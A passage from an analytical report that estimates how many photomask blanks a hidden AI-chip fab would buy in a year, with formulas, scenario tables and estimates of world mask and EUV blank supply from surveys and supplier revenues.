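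The 28% is the share of returns caused by data errors, so it doesn't give the overall return rate. If fabs returned one mask in 100, roughly one mask in 360 would come back because of a data error. Even a return rate of 3% would add only two or three blanks to an 80-mask set. The delay from returns matters more than the extra blanks, because mask shops took nearly 12 days on average to deliver a 10 nm or 7 nm mask, compared with six days at 28 nm.

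Wear matters more, at least for EUV. A DUV mask can develop haze even under its pellicle, when 193 nm light acts on trace chemicals and tiny crystals grow on the surface. The shop then has to remove the pellicle, clean the mask and fit a new pellicle, and each cleaning can thin the film slightly. DUV masks still last a long time. Glen Scheid, who manages operations at Micron's mask centre, said on the 2024 panel that the company gets hundreds of thousands of wafers from one immersion mask.

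EUV pellicles absorb some of the light and wear out quickly, so many fabs have gone without them. *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles* (Chen, 2025) cites reports that EUV users generally don't use them, although Hayashi said in 2022 that they were already in volume production. AI chipmakers have a stronger reason to use pellicles than memory makers do, because a particle can ruin a large processor, whereas memory chips have spare cells that can replace faulty ones. Harry Levinson, an independent lithography expert, said that a company making an 800 mm² die would probably want a pellicle.

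Without a pellicle, particles land on the pattern and the fab has to clean the mask, which gradually damages it. Chen's *Mask Contamination* collects evidence from three chipmakers. TSMC found that oxygen from the cleaning process gets through the mirror's ruthenium cap and forms an oxide underneath, which makes the surface peel. Samsung found that a standard acid mixture could change the width of the absorber lines after as few as ten cleanings. Micron measured changes in a newer type of absorber after a single cleaning, and after ten, some delicate patterns had lost much of their tolerance for errors in focus and exposure. Separately, EUV light and the hydrogen and water vapour in the scanner can blister the mask.

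Chen assumes that a mask needs cleaning about every 20,000 wafers, a figure from Micron, and wears out after ten cleanings, or 200,000 wafers. He counts 20,000 wafers as two weeks' work and concludes that a fab would have to replace each EUV mask twice a year. But at that rate a mask would last 20 weeks, so the fab would have to replace it between two and three times a year.

This rate applies only if the mask is in constant use. A design with 20 EUV masks would need 20 scanners to keep every mask in use, and the fab would process about 43,000 wafers a month. In a smaller fab, the masks take turns on a few scanners and wear more slowly. If the fab processes W wafers of the design a year and a mask lasts for H wafers, wear leads to W/H replacements a year for each mask in the set. The table applies this formula to a fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year, with one copy of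 each mask.

| Assumption about EUV mask life | Wafers per mask | Replacements per mask per year | Blanks a year for 20 EUV masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaning every 10,000 wafers, ten cleanings | 100,000 | 1.2 | 26 |
| A cleaning every 20,000 wafers, ten cleanings | 200,000 | 0.6 | 13 |
| The 200,000-wafer life, tripled by a pellicle | 600,000 | 0.2 | 4 |

The interval of 10,000 wafers corresponds to a target ASML once set for how often a particle should land on a mask. The threefold gain is an opinion from the eBeam Initiative's 2025 survey, in which 57% of respondents said pellicles would extend EUV mask life by up to three times. Chen cautions that a pellicle may hinder the hydrogen that removes contamination from the mask and so lead to more cleaning.

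The limit of ten cleanings is also uncertain. Micron saw the damage in especially vulnerable patterns, so a mask with coarser features might last longer. TSMC says it has developed a dry cleaning method to replace the traditional one and has cut the number of particles landing on its masks from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to single digits. Chen's articles focus on EUV's problems, and his estimate that a mask lasts 200,000 wafers is probably nearer the pessimistic end for a well-run fab.

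He also quotes a talk in which Scheid put the life of DUV masks at five times that of EUV masks. At that ratio, a DUV mask would last a million wafers, and the example fab would replace about seven of its 60 DUV masks a year, using eight blanks. People in the industry disagree about the size of the gap. In the 2024 survey, 45% said that an EUV mask without a pellicle lasts less than 40% as long as a DUV mask with one. Scheid thought the answers depended on how far each company had got with EUV.

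Masks wear out with use, so demand for replacement blanks grows with output, unlike demand for the first set. This effect is small for DUV, but a busy EUV fab without pellicles could use as many blanks on replacements in a year as it used for its first set of EUV masks.

### Duplicates

A fab needs duplicate masks if several scanners print the same layer at once. At Chen's rate of around 1,400 wafers a day, one EUV scanner could print a layer on every wafer in a fab making up to 43,000 a month, so a small hidden fab wouldn't need duplicates for speed.

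A hidden fab might still want duplicate EUV masks because masks spend time away from the scanner. Russell said that Micron, which doesn't use EUV pellicles, needs duplicates to keep its scanners running while other masks are being cleaned or inspected. Levinson said on the 2025 panel that the number of EUV masks is rising significantly, partly because of this need, the masks' short life and the growing number of EUV layers. None of the panellists gave an average number of copies. Two per EUV layer is a reasonable guess for a fab that works without pellicles.

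If a fab rotates two copies of a mask, each prints half the wafers and wears out half as fast. The fab buys twice as many masks at the start but replaces the same number of worn masks each year. With c copies of each mask, the fab replaces each copy W/(c × H) times a year, so the total for each mask is still W/H.

Fabs also have reason to keep spares because if the only copy of a mask is damaged, production of that design stops until a replacement arrives. The wait might be two weeks for a commercial fab but could be longer for a hidden fab that had to disguise each order, so a hidden fab has more reason to buy a complete spare set at the start.

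### Design revisions

Chips often come back from the fab with bugs, or with a weakness that makes too many of them fail. Engineers then revise the design, and the number of new masks they need depends on which layers change.

A fab builds the transistors first and adds the wiring on top. Designers usually scatter some spare transistors around the chip. If they later find a logic error, they can often fix it by rewiring these spares in a metal-only revision, which changes only some of the metal and via masks. The fab can apply the revision to wafers that already have finished transistors and are waiting for wiring, which saves weeks.

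A correction that adds or enlarges transistors, or moves a block of circuits, requires new transistor masks and new masks for the contacts and wires above them. The designers may be able to keep a few coarse masks in this full revision, but an estimate should assume that the shop remakes the whole set.

A metal-only revision uses far more blanks at a DUV-only fab than at one with EUV. If the revision changes the four lowest metal layers and the vias that connect them, a fab using single EUV exposures would remake about eight masks, a tenth of an 80-mask set. On SMIC's DUV-only N+3 process, the same layers can take around 30 masks, a third of a 90-mask set. Allowing for scrap, the EUV fab would use nine blanks and the DUV-only fab 32.

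Public evidence on how often chips need revisions is limited. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, about 14% of chip projects needed no revision after the first silicon. The survey covered all kinds of chips, from simple controllers to processors, and the 14% does not show whether the other projects needed a few new masks or a full set. Nvidia has also revised a large AI processor, telling investors in August 2024 that it had changed a mask for Blackwell to improve production yield.

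One metal-only revision per design is a reasonable central assumption, with one full revision as the bad case. Chipmakers have good reasons to avoid a full revision. Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics said that many of his customers now worry more about how fast masks arrive than about their cost, and want more assurance that the first print will work. A hidden fab could avoid most revisions by making a chip that already works on the same process. Moving a finished design to a different process would help less, because designers would have to redo the layout.

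### Test masks

Before a fab can make products, its engineers need masks with test patterns to adjust the scanners, measure how well layers line up, find the smallest feature that will print and calibrate the software that adds corrections to each pattern. Many of these tests take only one or two masks, but testing the whole process requires a complete test chip, which needs nearly as many masks as a product.

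Mask makers publish almost nothing about this. Jeon said on the 2025 panel that nobody knows the price of masks for the most advanced products in development, because chipmakers' own shops don't set prices as independent ones do. The number of development masks is also hard to find. A fab developing a process with EUV might go through one to three complete test sets, or roughly 90 to 260 blanks, but this is a guess, and a first attempt at an unfamiliar process could take more.

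A state with a declared fab could develop the process there and copy it at the hidden site. The test masks would be part of the declared fab's ordinary purchases. The hidden fab would need only enough masks, perhaps a few dozen, to check that its machines gave the same results. The mask shop also uses up plates when it sets up a new writer or etcher, but it can often use cheaper blanks for this.

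### The formula

These causes combine into an estimate of the blanks a fab uses in a year for one design, plus its test blanks:

B = (E / y_E + D / y_D) × c × (1 + v × f + w) + T

E and D are the numbers of EUV and DUV masks in the set, and y_E and y_D are their yields. The fab keeps c copies of each mask. In the last bracket, the 1 stands for the first set, v is the number of revisions in the year, f is the share of the set that each revision remakes, and w is the share of masks that the fab replaces because of returns or wear. T is the number of test blanks, counted once for the whole fab however many designs it makes.

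The first set in the central case has 20 EUV masks with a yield of 91% and 60 DUV masks with an assumed yield of 94%:

20 / 0.91 + 60 / 0.94 ≈ 22 + 64 = 86 blanks

With one copy of each mask and no revisions, replacements or test masks, B is 86, which is the set of 80 plus six blanks for scrap. Using the 2017 EUV yield would raise the total to 95. A second copy of every mask would double it to 172, and so would one full revision. With both, the fab would use about 340 blanks. The number of copies and the kind of revision matter much more than the exact yield, but they also have the weakest public evidence of all the inputs.

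An analyst should work out EUV and DUV blanks separately, because c, f and w can differ between them. The metal-only revision shows why. It remakes eight masks, or 10% of the set, and applying that 10% to all 86 blanks would add about two EUV and six DUV blanks. In fact all eight masks are EUV, so the revision uses nine EUV blanks and no DUV ones. The combined total is almost the same, but the first method understates the EUV demand by a factor of four. The formula for EUV blanks alone is

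B_EUV = (E / y_E) × c_E × (1 + v × f_E + w_E) + T_E

and the one for DUV has the same form.

If the design stays in production for a second year, the fab already has its first set, so the 1 drops out. Its purchases for that design then depend only on revisions, returns and wear.

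## A hidden fab's yearly blank demand in three cases

The number of blanks a hidden fab uses in a year depends mostly on what it is doing that year. The estimates below cover three fabs. The single-design fab makes one chip, unchanged all year, from one mask set. The start-up fab is still getting its process to work and buys test masks, two mask sets for each of two designs, and corrected masks when the designs fail. The established fab has four designs in production and keeps two copies of each mask so that it can print a layer on two scanners at once.

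### Inputs

Each fab has two versions, one with EUV and one without. With EUV, a mask set has 20 EUV and 60 DUV masks. Without EUV, the fab makes 7 nm-class chips and a set has 90 DUV masks. The mask shop delivers 91% of the EUV masks it starts and 94% of the DUV masks. An EUV mask lasts 200,000 wafers and a DUV mask lasts a million wafers. A full revision remakes the whole set. A metal-only revision remakes eight EUV masks at a fab with EUV, or 30 DUV masks at a DUV-only fab.

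| Input for the year | Single-design fab | Start-up fab | Established fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 10,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Designs launched during the year | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Older designs still in production | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Copies of each mask | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full revisions per new design | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Metal-only revisions per new design | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete test sets | 0 | 2 | 1 |

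These entries are assumptions, and some are generous. For example, two launches a year is fast for one AI chipmaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, says that both versions of Huawei's 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, use the same compute die. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports plans for two versions of the 960 in 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. If the two 960s also share a die, Huawei is launching about one new compute die a year.

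The established fab's output is also high for a secret plant. At the scanner speeds Chen assumes, printing 20 EUV layers on 40,000 wafers a month would take about 19 EUV scanners. ASML shipped only 48 in 2025, and a state would struggle to hide 19 of them, so the established fab is more plausible without EUV.

### The three totals

The blank demand formula covers one design. For a fab with several, it is easier to count in mask sets. For each kind of blank,

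B = (M / y) × [n × c × (1 + r) + W / H + t]

M is the number of masks of that kind in a set. As before, y is their yield, c is the number of copies, W is the number of wafers processed in the year and H is the number of wafers a mask survives. The fab launches n designs during the year and buys t test sets. Revisions remake a share r of each new set, and r can exceed 1 if there are several revisions. Designs from earlier years add only to W.

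The start-up fab with EUV processes 24,000 wafers in the year. For its EUV masks, r is 1.4, the sum of 1 for the full revision and 8/20 for the metal-only one. For its DUV masks, r is 1 because the metal-only revision doesn't change them.

EUV: 20 / 0.91 × [2 × 2 × 2.4 + 0.12 + 2] ≈ 258 blanks

DUV: 60 / 0.94 × [2 × 2 × 2 + 0.024 + 2] ≈ 640 blanks

| | Fab with EUV: EUV blanks | Fab with EUV: DUV blanks | Fab with EUV: total | DUV-only fab: all DUV |
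|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-design fab | 35 | 72 | 107 | 107 |
| Start-up fab | 258 | 640 | 898 | 1,087 |
| Established fab | 198 | 350 | 548 | 652 |

The single-design fab needs 107 blanks in its first year, with or without EUV. The DUV-only version starts with a larger mask set, but the EUV version wears out more masks, and the two differences happen to cancel out. In a second year with the same design, the fab needs only about 21 blanks with EUV and 11 without.

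The established fab uses fewer blanks than the start-up fab, even though it makes 20 times as many wafers, because it has no full revisions and already owns the masks for two of its designs. If it launched all four designs in the same year, its total with EUV would rise from 548 to about 930, slightly above the start-up fab's. Mask life affects demand more in this case than in the other two. If EUV masks lasted only 100,000 wafers, the established fab would use 53 more EUV blanks, an increase of about a quarter.

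### Which inputs matter most

The start-up fab is the best one for testing the inputs because only it has test masks and both kinds of revision. Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others at their start-up values, which give about 900 blanks with EUV and 1,090 without. Rows are sorted by the size of the effect at the fab with EUV.

| Input | Range | Blanks, fab with EUV | Blanks, DUV-only fab |
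|---|---|---|---|
| Designs launched | 1 to 4 | 540–1,620 | 640–1,980 |
| Copies of each mask | 1 to 3 | 540–1,260 | 640–1,530 |
| Full revisions per design | 0 to 2 | 550–1,240 | 700–1,470 |
| Masks in a set | 75 to 95 with EUV, 80 to 126 without | 840–1,060 | 980–1,470 |
| Complete test sets | 1 to 3 | 810–980 | 990–1,180 |
| EUV mask yield | 95% to 64% | 890–1,000 | – |
| Metal-only revisions per design | 0 to 3 | 860–970 | 960–1,340 |
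| DUV mask yield | 98% to 84% | 870–970 | 1,040–1,220 |
| Wafers a month | 1,000 to 10,000 | 900–910 | 1,090–1,100 |

The number of designs ranks first partly because its range is wide. At the fab with EUV, one more design adds about 360 blanks, one more copy of every mask also adds about 360, and one more full revision per design adds about 340. These three inputs matter most because each adds whole mask sets and they multiply one another. If the start-up fab launched one design, kept one copy of each mask and needed no revisions, it would use only about 260 blanks, two-thirds of them for test masks.

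Metal-only revisions matter more to the DUV-only fab than test sets or yield, because three of them remake the equivalent of a full set.

The DUV-only fab has a wide range of mask set sizes because it covers both 7 nm-class and 5 nm-class chips. A state trying to make denser chips without EUV would need larger mask sets and so buy noticeably more blanks.

### Why demand peaks before there are many chips

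A fab can't print a layer until it has the mask for it, so it buys nearly a whole set before it finishes its first product wafer. JP Morgan analysts quoted by 3DTested estimate that Chinese production takes about six months from starting a wafer to completing the chip, and two more to package it and assemble the module. An experienced fab elsewhere might be quicker.

A start-up fab also gets few or no sellable chips from most of its masks, because test sets print no product and sets with serious design errors print mostly scrap. If only a quarter of its dies work, compared with half at the other two fabs, and each die is the size of an Nvidia H100's, the start-up fab with EUV would make about 380,000 good dies in the year. It would use nearly 2,400 blanks per million good dies, compared with 28 at the single-design fab and 36 at the established fab.

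Because of the same delays, the start-up total is probably too high for a single year. Engineers often find the errors that call for a full revision only when they test finished chips, at least six months after the first product wafers start. Before those wafers start, the fab has to run test wafers to get the process working. If these two steps took most of a year, the fab would need the two test sets and the first product sets in the first year and the revisions in the second. The fab with EUV would then use about 515 blanks in the first year and 380 in the second, and the DUV-only fab would use about 575 and 510.

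Most of these purchases would come several months before any finished chips, so an inspector who could spot them would have some warning. But a state could avoid most of this peak by doing the start-up work at a declared fab, and its hidden fab's initial demand would then be much like that of the single-design fab.

### Blanks and wafer output

How many dies a fab gets from a wafer depends on their size. A common approximation for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A is

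N ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second allows for the dies lost at the round edge. Nvidia's H100 die measures 814 mm², close to the 858 mm² that a scanner can expose at once. On a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

If half of them work, 10,000 wafers a month produce

10,000 × 12 × 63 × 0.5 ≈ 3.8 million good dies a year

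The fab could print all of them with one mask set, or two if it kept a spare.

The yield of one half is a guess, because SMIC, the most relevant example for a DUV-only fab, doesn't publish its yields. People familiar with Huawei's plans called China's chip production yields "underwhelming" in a Bloomberg report that Gulf News carried as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Tom's Hardware says SMIC's 7 nm-class process produces substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents.

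Estimates by Patel and colleagues give a rough lower figure for yield. They put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and said that a single-digit percentage of it could produce more than a million Ascend dies. Epoch AI puts the die in Huawei's 910C processor at about 665 mm², so a wafer holds about 80. Nine per cent of the capacity, the top of the single-digit range, is 48,600 wafers a year, or 3.9 million dies. If the million is a yearly figure, the yield must be at least 26%. Patel and colleagues' claim that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month looks wrong, because that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size before any losses.

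Smaller dies have better yields because each die is less likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. If half of the 814 mm² dies work, D is about 0.085 per square centimetre, and 71% of 400 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei went from two 665 mm² dies in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950. Smaller dies don't reduce the number of masks, because each mask holds two copies of the pattern instead of one.

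Changes in output or yield don't affect the blank count much. If the single-design fab with EUV doubled its output to 20,000 wafers a month, its blank demand would rise from 107 to about 128, only because masks would wear out faster. At 1,000 wafers a month it would still need 88. Demand for EUV blanks alone rises proportionally more with output, from 35 at 10,000 wafers a month to 48 at 20,000. Doubling output at the DUV-only fab adds only 11 blanks. A better yield gives more chips for no extra blanks.

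Huawei's production shows that a few mask sets can make many chips. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei had already run tens of thousands of wafers of its main compute die at SMIC. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend units, made up of 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. Each unit has two compute dies, so Huawei would need three million compute dies in only two designs. The 950 also appears to have separate input-output dies, which would need their own masks.

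The chips a country uses in a given year may have been printed with masks from an earlier year or another country. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and was still using them in 2025. TSMC had printed those dies in Taiwan with its own masks.

### What scale of fab would matter

Estimates of Huawei's output are a useful yardstick for a hidden fab, but they differ by a factor of four, even though Huawei is the most closely watched AI chipmaker in China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, lists several for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 AI chips from all of China, while sources familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives 812,000 shipped. Some of the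 gap comes from whether analysts count chips that use TSMC's dies.

The usual unit for comparing different chips is the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip's processing power as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million units in 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026) cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. By Epoch AI's performance figures, a B300 has about 3.4 times the processing power of an H100, so this range is about 210,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents.

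A hidden fab with EUV that ran 10,000 wafers a month could make 3.8 million H100-class dies a year, over four times Epoch AI's figure for Huawei. A DUV-only fab running as many wafers could make 2.4 million 910Cs a year, with 80 dies per wafer, half of them good, and two dies in each 910C. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, so this output would equal about 1.4 million H100s. At a yield of 25%, it would equal 720,000 H100s, a little less than Epoch's figure for Huawei.

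Fabs much smaller than these would still matter to an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the training limits in several proposals and found that bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Reaching 10²⁷ would take 100,000 H100s nearly ten months.

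The chips could also be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each, and they think a state that had the chips could probably hide each centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The next table shows how many wafers and blanks a hidden fab would need for a year's output. It assumes that a fab with EUV makes one H100-equivalent from each good 814 mm² die, that a DUV-only fab makes 910Cs, and that half the dies work. It ignores packaging losses. It also assumes that each fab makes one design from one mask set, without revisions or test masks.

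| H100-equivalents in a year | Wafers, fab with EUV | Wafers, DUV-only fab | Blanks, fab with EUV | Blanks, DUV-only fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 320 | 830 | 86 | 96 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 8,300 | 86 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 83,000 | 91 | 104 |

Output rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but blank demand rises by less than 10%. A DUV-only fab could make 100,000 H100-equivalents a year from about 700 wafers a month, 1.5% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025. That many chips would be enough to matter under any of these proposals, although under the loosest limit the state would have to run them for most of a year. A plant that small would be uneconomic, but a state breaking an agreement may not care.

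For the same reason, tracking blanks would do little to reveal that a declared fab was secretly making extra chips. The fab could run another 700 wafers a month of a design it already makes and need hardly any new masks.

The hidden fab might have more trouble with memory than with masks. By Patel and colleagues' figures, a 910C needs about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Making 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 167,000 910Cs and 1.35 million stacks, two-thirds of what they expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce in 2026. A state could reduce this need by designing its chips for ordinary memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this for one version of the 950, which has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

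## Estimating how many blanks the world ships

By the estimates above, a hidden fab uses about 100 to 1,100 blanks in its busiest year. Nobody seems to publish a free, complete count of world shipments to compare this with, so an analyst has to estimate shipments from the number of masks the industry makes, blank suppliers' revenue and, for EUV, the number of new chip designs that need masks.

### Masks counted in surveys

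The eBeam Initiative's surveys of mask makers, which supplied the yields used earlier, also include mask counts. The table combines figures from the initiative's 2020 survey and two Semiconductor Engineering articles, *EUV Mask Blank Biz Heats Up* and a report on the 2019 survey. The count for 2016–17 is calculated from the 27% growth that Semiconductor Digest reported for the following year. The blank counts are the number of all masks divided by a yield of 94%, and the number of EUV masks divided by each year's EUV yield.

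| Survey period (July to June) | Companies | Masks | Blanks used | EUV masks | EUV blanks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 10 | about 462,000 | 492,000 | 1,041 | 1,600 |
| 2017–18 | 10 | 587,233 | 625,000 | 2,185 | 3,000 |
| 2018–19 | 11 | 599,536 | 638,000 | 2,789 | 3,800 |
| 2019–20 | 10 | 558,834 | 595,000 | – | – |

The fall of 7% in the last year may only reflect the change in the group of companies surveyed.

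These counts leave out mask makers that did not take part. The missing companies are probably smaller shops that serve older fabs, some of them in China, since a survey of ten or eleven companies would be of little use without the big ones. If the participants made 70% to 90% of the world's masks, which is a guess, the world used about 660,000 to 910,000 blanks a year around 2020.

No later count seems to be public. In the publicised part of the eBeam Initiative (2025) survey, which covered opinions, 64% of respondents expected mask revenues to rise that year. Some evidence suggests that the number of DUV blanks has not grown much recently. In July 2026, Eiichiro Ikeda, chief executive of the Japanese blank maker HOYA, told analysts that the company had not invested in more DUV capacity, so its DUV volumes were not rising much (HOYA, *2027年3月期第1四半期決算説明会トランスクリプト*, 2026). Other suppliers may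 have expanded. Allowing for growth of up to 20% since 2020 raises the top of the range to about 1.1 million.

EUV blanks need a separate update because the surveys covered only the start of that business. If EUV blank use has grown by 15% to 25% a year since 2018–19, it would have reached 8,700 to 14,400 blanks a year by 2024–25. HOYA's recent growth rate is in that range. Growth was probably faster around 2020, when chipmakers were moving EUV into mass production, but mask shops were also learning to waste fewer blanks.

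### Forecasts an agency could buy

Two organisations sell the missing figures. The industry association SEMI publishes its *Photomask Market Characterization Report* (2026) every year and charges non-members $2,500 for it. It includes a forecast of world demand for masks, in units, by type of lithography. SEMI sends a questionnaire to mask suppliers and checks the answers against its own model of how many masks chipmakers need.

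TechInsights updates a similar forecast twice a year. Its *Reticles Demand H2 2025 Update* (2026) covers shipments of reticles (masks) from 1989 to five years ahead, with separate figures for each kind of scanner, including EUV and immersion DUV. Those separate figures would be most useful for assessing a DUV-only fab's extra demand for immersion masks.

Both products forecast masks, so an analyst estimating blanks would still have to add scrapped and test plates. Their free summaries contain no unit figures. SEMI's revenue estimate is public, at $5.561 billion for 2024 with 5% growth expected in 2025. But Jeon, formerly of Samsung, said on Semiconductor Engineering's 2025 panel that it somewhat underrepresents chipmakers' own shops, which make most EUV masks.

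### What the suppliers earn

HOYA and AGC, another Japanese company, make nearly all the EUV blanks on the market. Neither publishes how many it sells.

AGC expected its EUV blank sales to reach ¥40 billion in 2024, according to Quartr's *AGC (5201) IR Day 2024 Day 2 summary*. That is about $260 million at the rate of ¥152.91 to the dollar in Japan IR's *HOYA Corporation* (2026). When it announced an expansion in 2020, AGC (2020) had set targets for 2025 of ¥40 billion or more in EUV blank sales and half the world market. AGC (2023) announced a further expansion, with support from the Japanese government, and said that several makers of both logic and memory chips were using its blanks.

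HOYA's blank sales are harder to estimate. Its annual securities filing, the *有価証券報告書* (2026), groups blanks with masks for display screens and glass for hard disks. In earnings calls, the company gives growth rates for blanks but no sales figures. The closest published total is for its Information Technology segment, which also includes camera lenses and other optical parts. The segment had sales of ¥354.8 billion in the year to March 2026, according to HOYA's *A 10-Minute Synopsis of the Integrated Report 2026* (2026). HOYA calls mask blanks and disk glass the segment's core products, so it seems reasonable to assume that blanks make up between a third and a half of these sales, or ¥118 billion to ¥177 billion.

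The growth rates help to split that between EUV and DUV. HOYA's *Transcript of FY25 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) gives growth of 17% for all blanks in the first quarter of 2026, excluding currency effects, and roughly 25% for EUV blanks. HOYA gave no number for DUV that quarter, but its DUV sales grew by about 5% in the next one. If s is the share of EUV in blank sales a year earlier, then

25% × s + 5% × (1 − s) = 17%

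and s is 60%. The result is sensitive to the DUV figure. With no DUV growth at all, s would be 68%, and with 10% growth it would be 47%.

On these assumptions, HOYA sells between ¥71 billion and ¥106 billion of EUV blanks a year. Adding AGC's ¥40 billion gives a world market of ¥111 billion to ¥146 billion, or about $730 million to $960 million. This estimate leaves out any growth at AGC since 2024 and S&S Tech, a South Korean company that Samsung has been bringing in as an alternative supplier.

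### What a blank costs

Dividing revenue by price gives a number of blanks, but public prices are scarce and old. In 2018 analysts told Semiconductor Engineering that an EUV blank with few defects, inspected with EUV light, cost more than $100,000, about ten times the price of an optical (DUV) blank. EUV blanks with looser specifications, which chipmakers bought for development work, cost far less.

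Prices could have risen or fallen since then. Geoff Akiki, who ran HOYA's blanks business, said in the same article that prices had historically fallen as a technology matured. But in July 2026 Ikeda said that rising prices were contributing to HOYA's growth. Blanks with fewer defects sell for more, and chipmakers now use a considerable number of phase-shift EUV blanks, which print sharper patterns, for 2 nm chips.

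An average price of $50,000 to $100,000 per blank allows for a mix of production and development grades. At those prices, annual sales of $730 million to $960 million correspond to between 7,300 and 19,000 EUV blanks.

The 2018 comparison implies a price of around $10,000 for a DUV blank, which can only apply to the best blanks. If all of the roughly 600,000 masks in the 2019 survey had used blanks at that price, the blanks alone would have cost about $6 billion, more than SEMI's figure for the entire mask market in 2024.

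MarketPublishers' *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* (2026) gives a lower average price for 2025, $30,220 per square metre, on world sales of 57,093 square metres. A standard 152 mm plate has an area of 0.023 square metres, so it would cost about $700 at that price. World sales can't have exceeded about 2.5 million standard plates, and the real number must be far lower because the total includes the much larger plates that display makers use.

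Multiplying area by price gives a market of about $1.73 billion. Subtracting $730 million to $960 million for EUV blanks leaves $770 million to $1 billion for everything else, including display blanks. That is at most about $1,250 for each of the 800,000 DUV blanks. This low average is believable because about three-quarters of the masks in the 2018 survey were laser-written and so mostly coarse. The rest, mostly written with electron beams, would need about 210,000 blanks a year. Even if the whole $1 billion went to those blanks, they would average less than $5,000 each, so $10,000 was probably the price of only a small share of blanks, the top grade.

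This is a check on the mask surveys more than a separate estimate. The revenue is compatible with 800,000 blanks, but also with 600,000 or a million at a slightly different average price.

### Who leads the EUV market

Market-research summaries, unlike HOYA, rank AGC as the larger supplier of EUV mask blanks. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* credits AGC with more than 59% of the market and the two largest makers with about 93%, which leaves around 34% for HOYA. Valuates Reports' *EUV Mask Blanks Market Size to Reach USD 1.36 Billion by 2031* (2025) contains nearly identical sentences, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

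HOYA claims an "exceptionally high market share" in its *Review of Operations* and says it intends to keep its lead. Its share figures are its own estimates by value, according to its *Information Technology Business*. Komachine, a trade directory, puts HOYA's share of EUV blanks at over 75% but doesn't show where the number comes from.

AGC's own sales figure suggests that its market share is below 59%. Valuates Reports values the whole EUV blank market at $591 million in 2024, and AGC's ¥40 billion in sales would be 44% of that. HOYA's figures make the 59% look even less likely. If ¥40 billion were 59% of the market, HOYA's 34% would be ¥23 billion. Since EUV makes up 60% of HOYA's blank sales, its revenue from all blanks would then be about ¥38 billion, only 11% of the segment in which it calls them a core product. A single new plant would also cost HOYA nearly two years of EUV blank revenue.

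On the revenue estimates above, HOYA has 64% to 73% of the two companies' combined EUV sales. AGC could still sell more plates than HOYA, but for a 59 to 34 split in AGC's favor, its average price would have to be about a fifth to a third of HOYA's. It seems much more likely that the split in plates is close to the split in revenue.

### Why market-research totals need care

These reports have other problems besides the share dispute. The Valuates Reports release puts blanks for integrated circuits at $1.557 billion in 2024 and quartz glass mask blanks at $2.75 billion. Plates for display makers might explain some of the gap, but MarketPublishers' total for all blanks, including those for displays, was only $1.73 billion a year later. Valuates Reports also attributes growth in EUV blanks to quartz, but suppliers make those blanks from a different glass.

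*Global EUV Litho Mask Blank Market Analysis and Forecast 2026-2032* calls AGC the global sales leader for several years running but gives its sales as "XX (k units)", apparently a placeholder that nobody filled in before publication.

PolicyRisk's *Hoya Corporation*, a page in a supply-chain database, has a worse error. It puts HOYA's capacity at about 5.5 million EUV blanks a year, nearly ten times the number of masks of all kinds in the surveys. At $50,000 each, those blanks would be worth $275 billion, while HOYA's revenue from all its businesses is about $6 billion. The page also lists a plant in Kumamoto, Japan, as HOYA's only EUV blank plant, although HOYA reported expanding its EUV blank plant in Singapore at the start of 2023.

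An analyst could easily find a number like this in a search and wrongly conclude that a hidden fab's EUV purchases were far too small to detect. The analyst can catch most such mistakes by multiplying the claimed volume by a plausible price and comparing the result with the supplier's revenue.

### Counting EUV designs

An estimate of EUV blanks can also start from demand. Chipmakers need a set of EUV masks for each new die. The number of masks in a set is fairly well documented, but there seems to be no public count of new dies a year, so the table assumes 150, with a range of 75 to 300.

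For logic chips, each case also assumes a mask yield of 91% and, as in the start-up fab's case, one metal-only revision that remakes 40% of the EUV masks.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New logic dies a year that use EUV | 75 | 150 | 300 |
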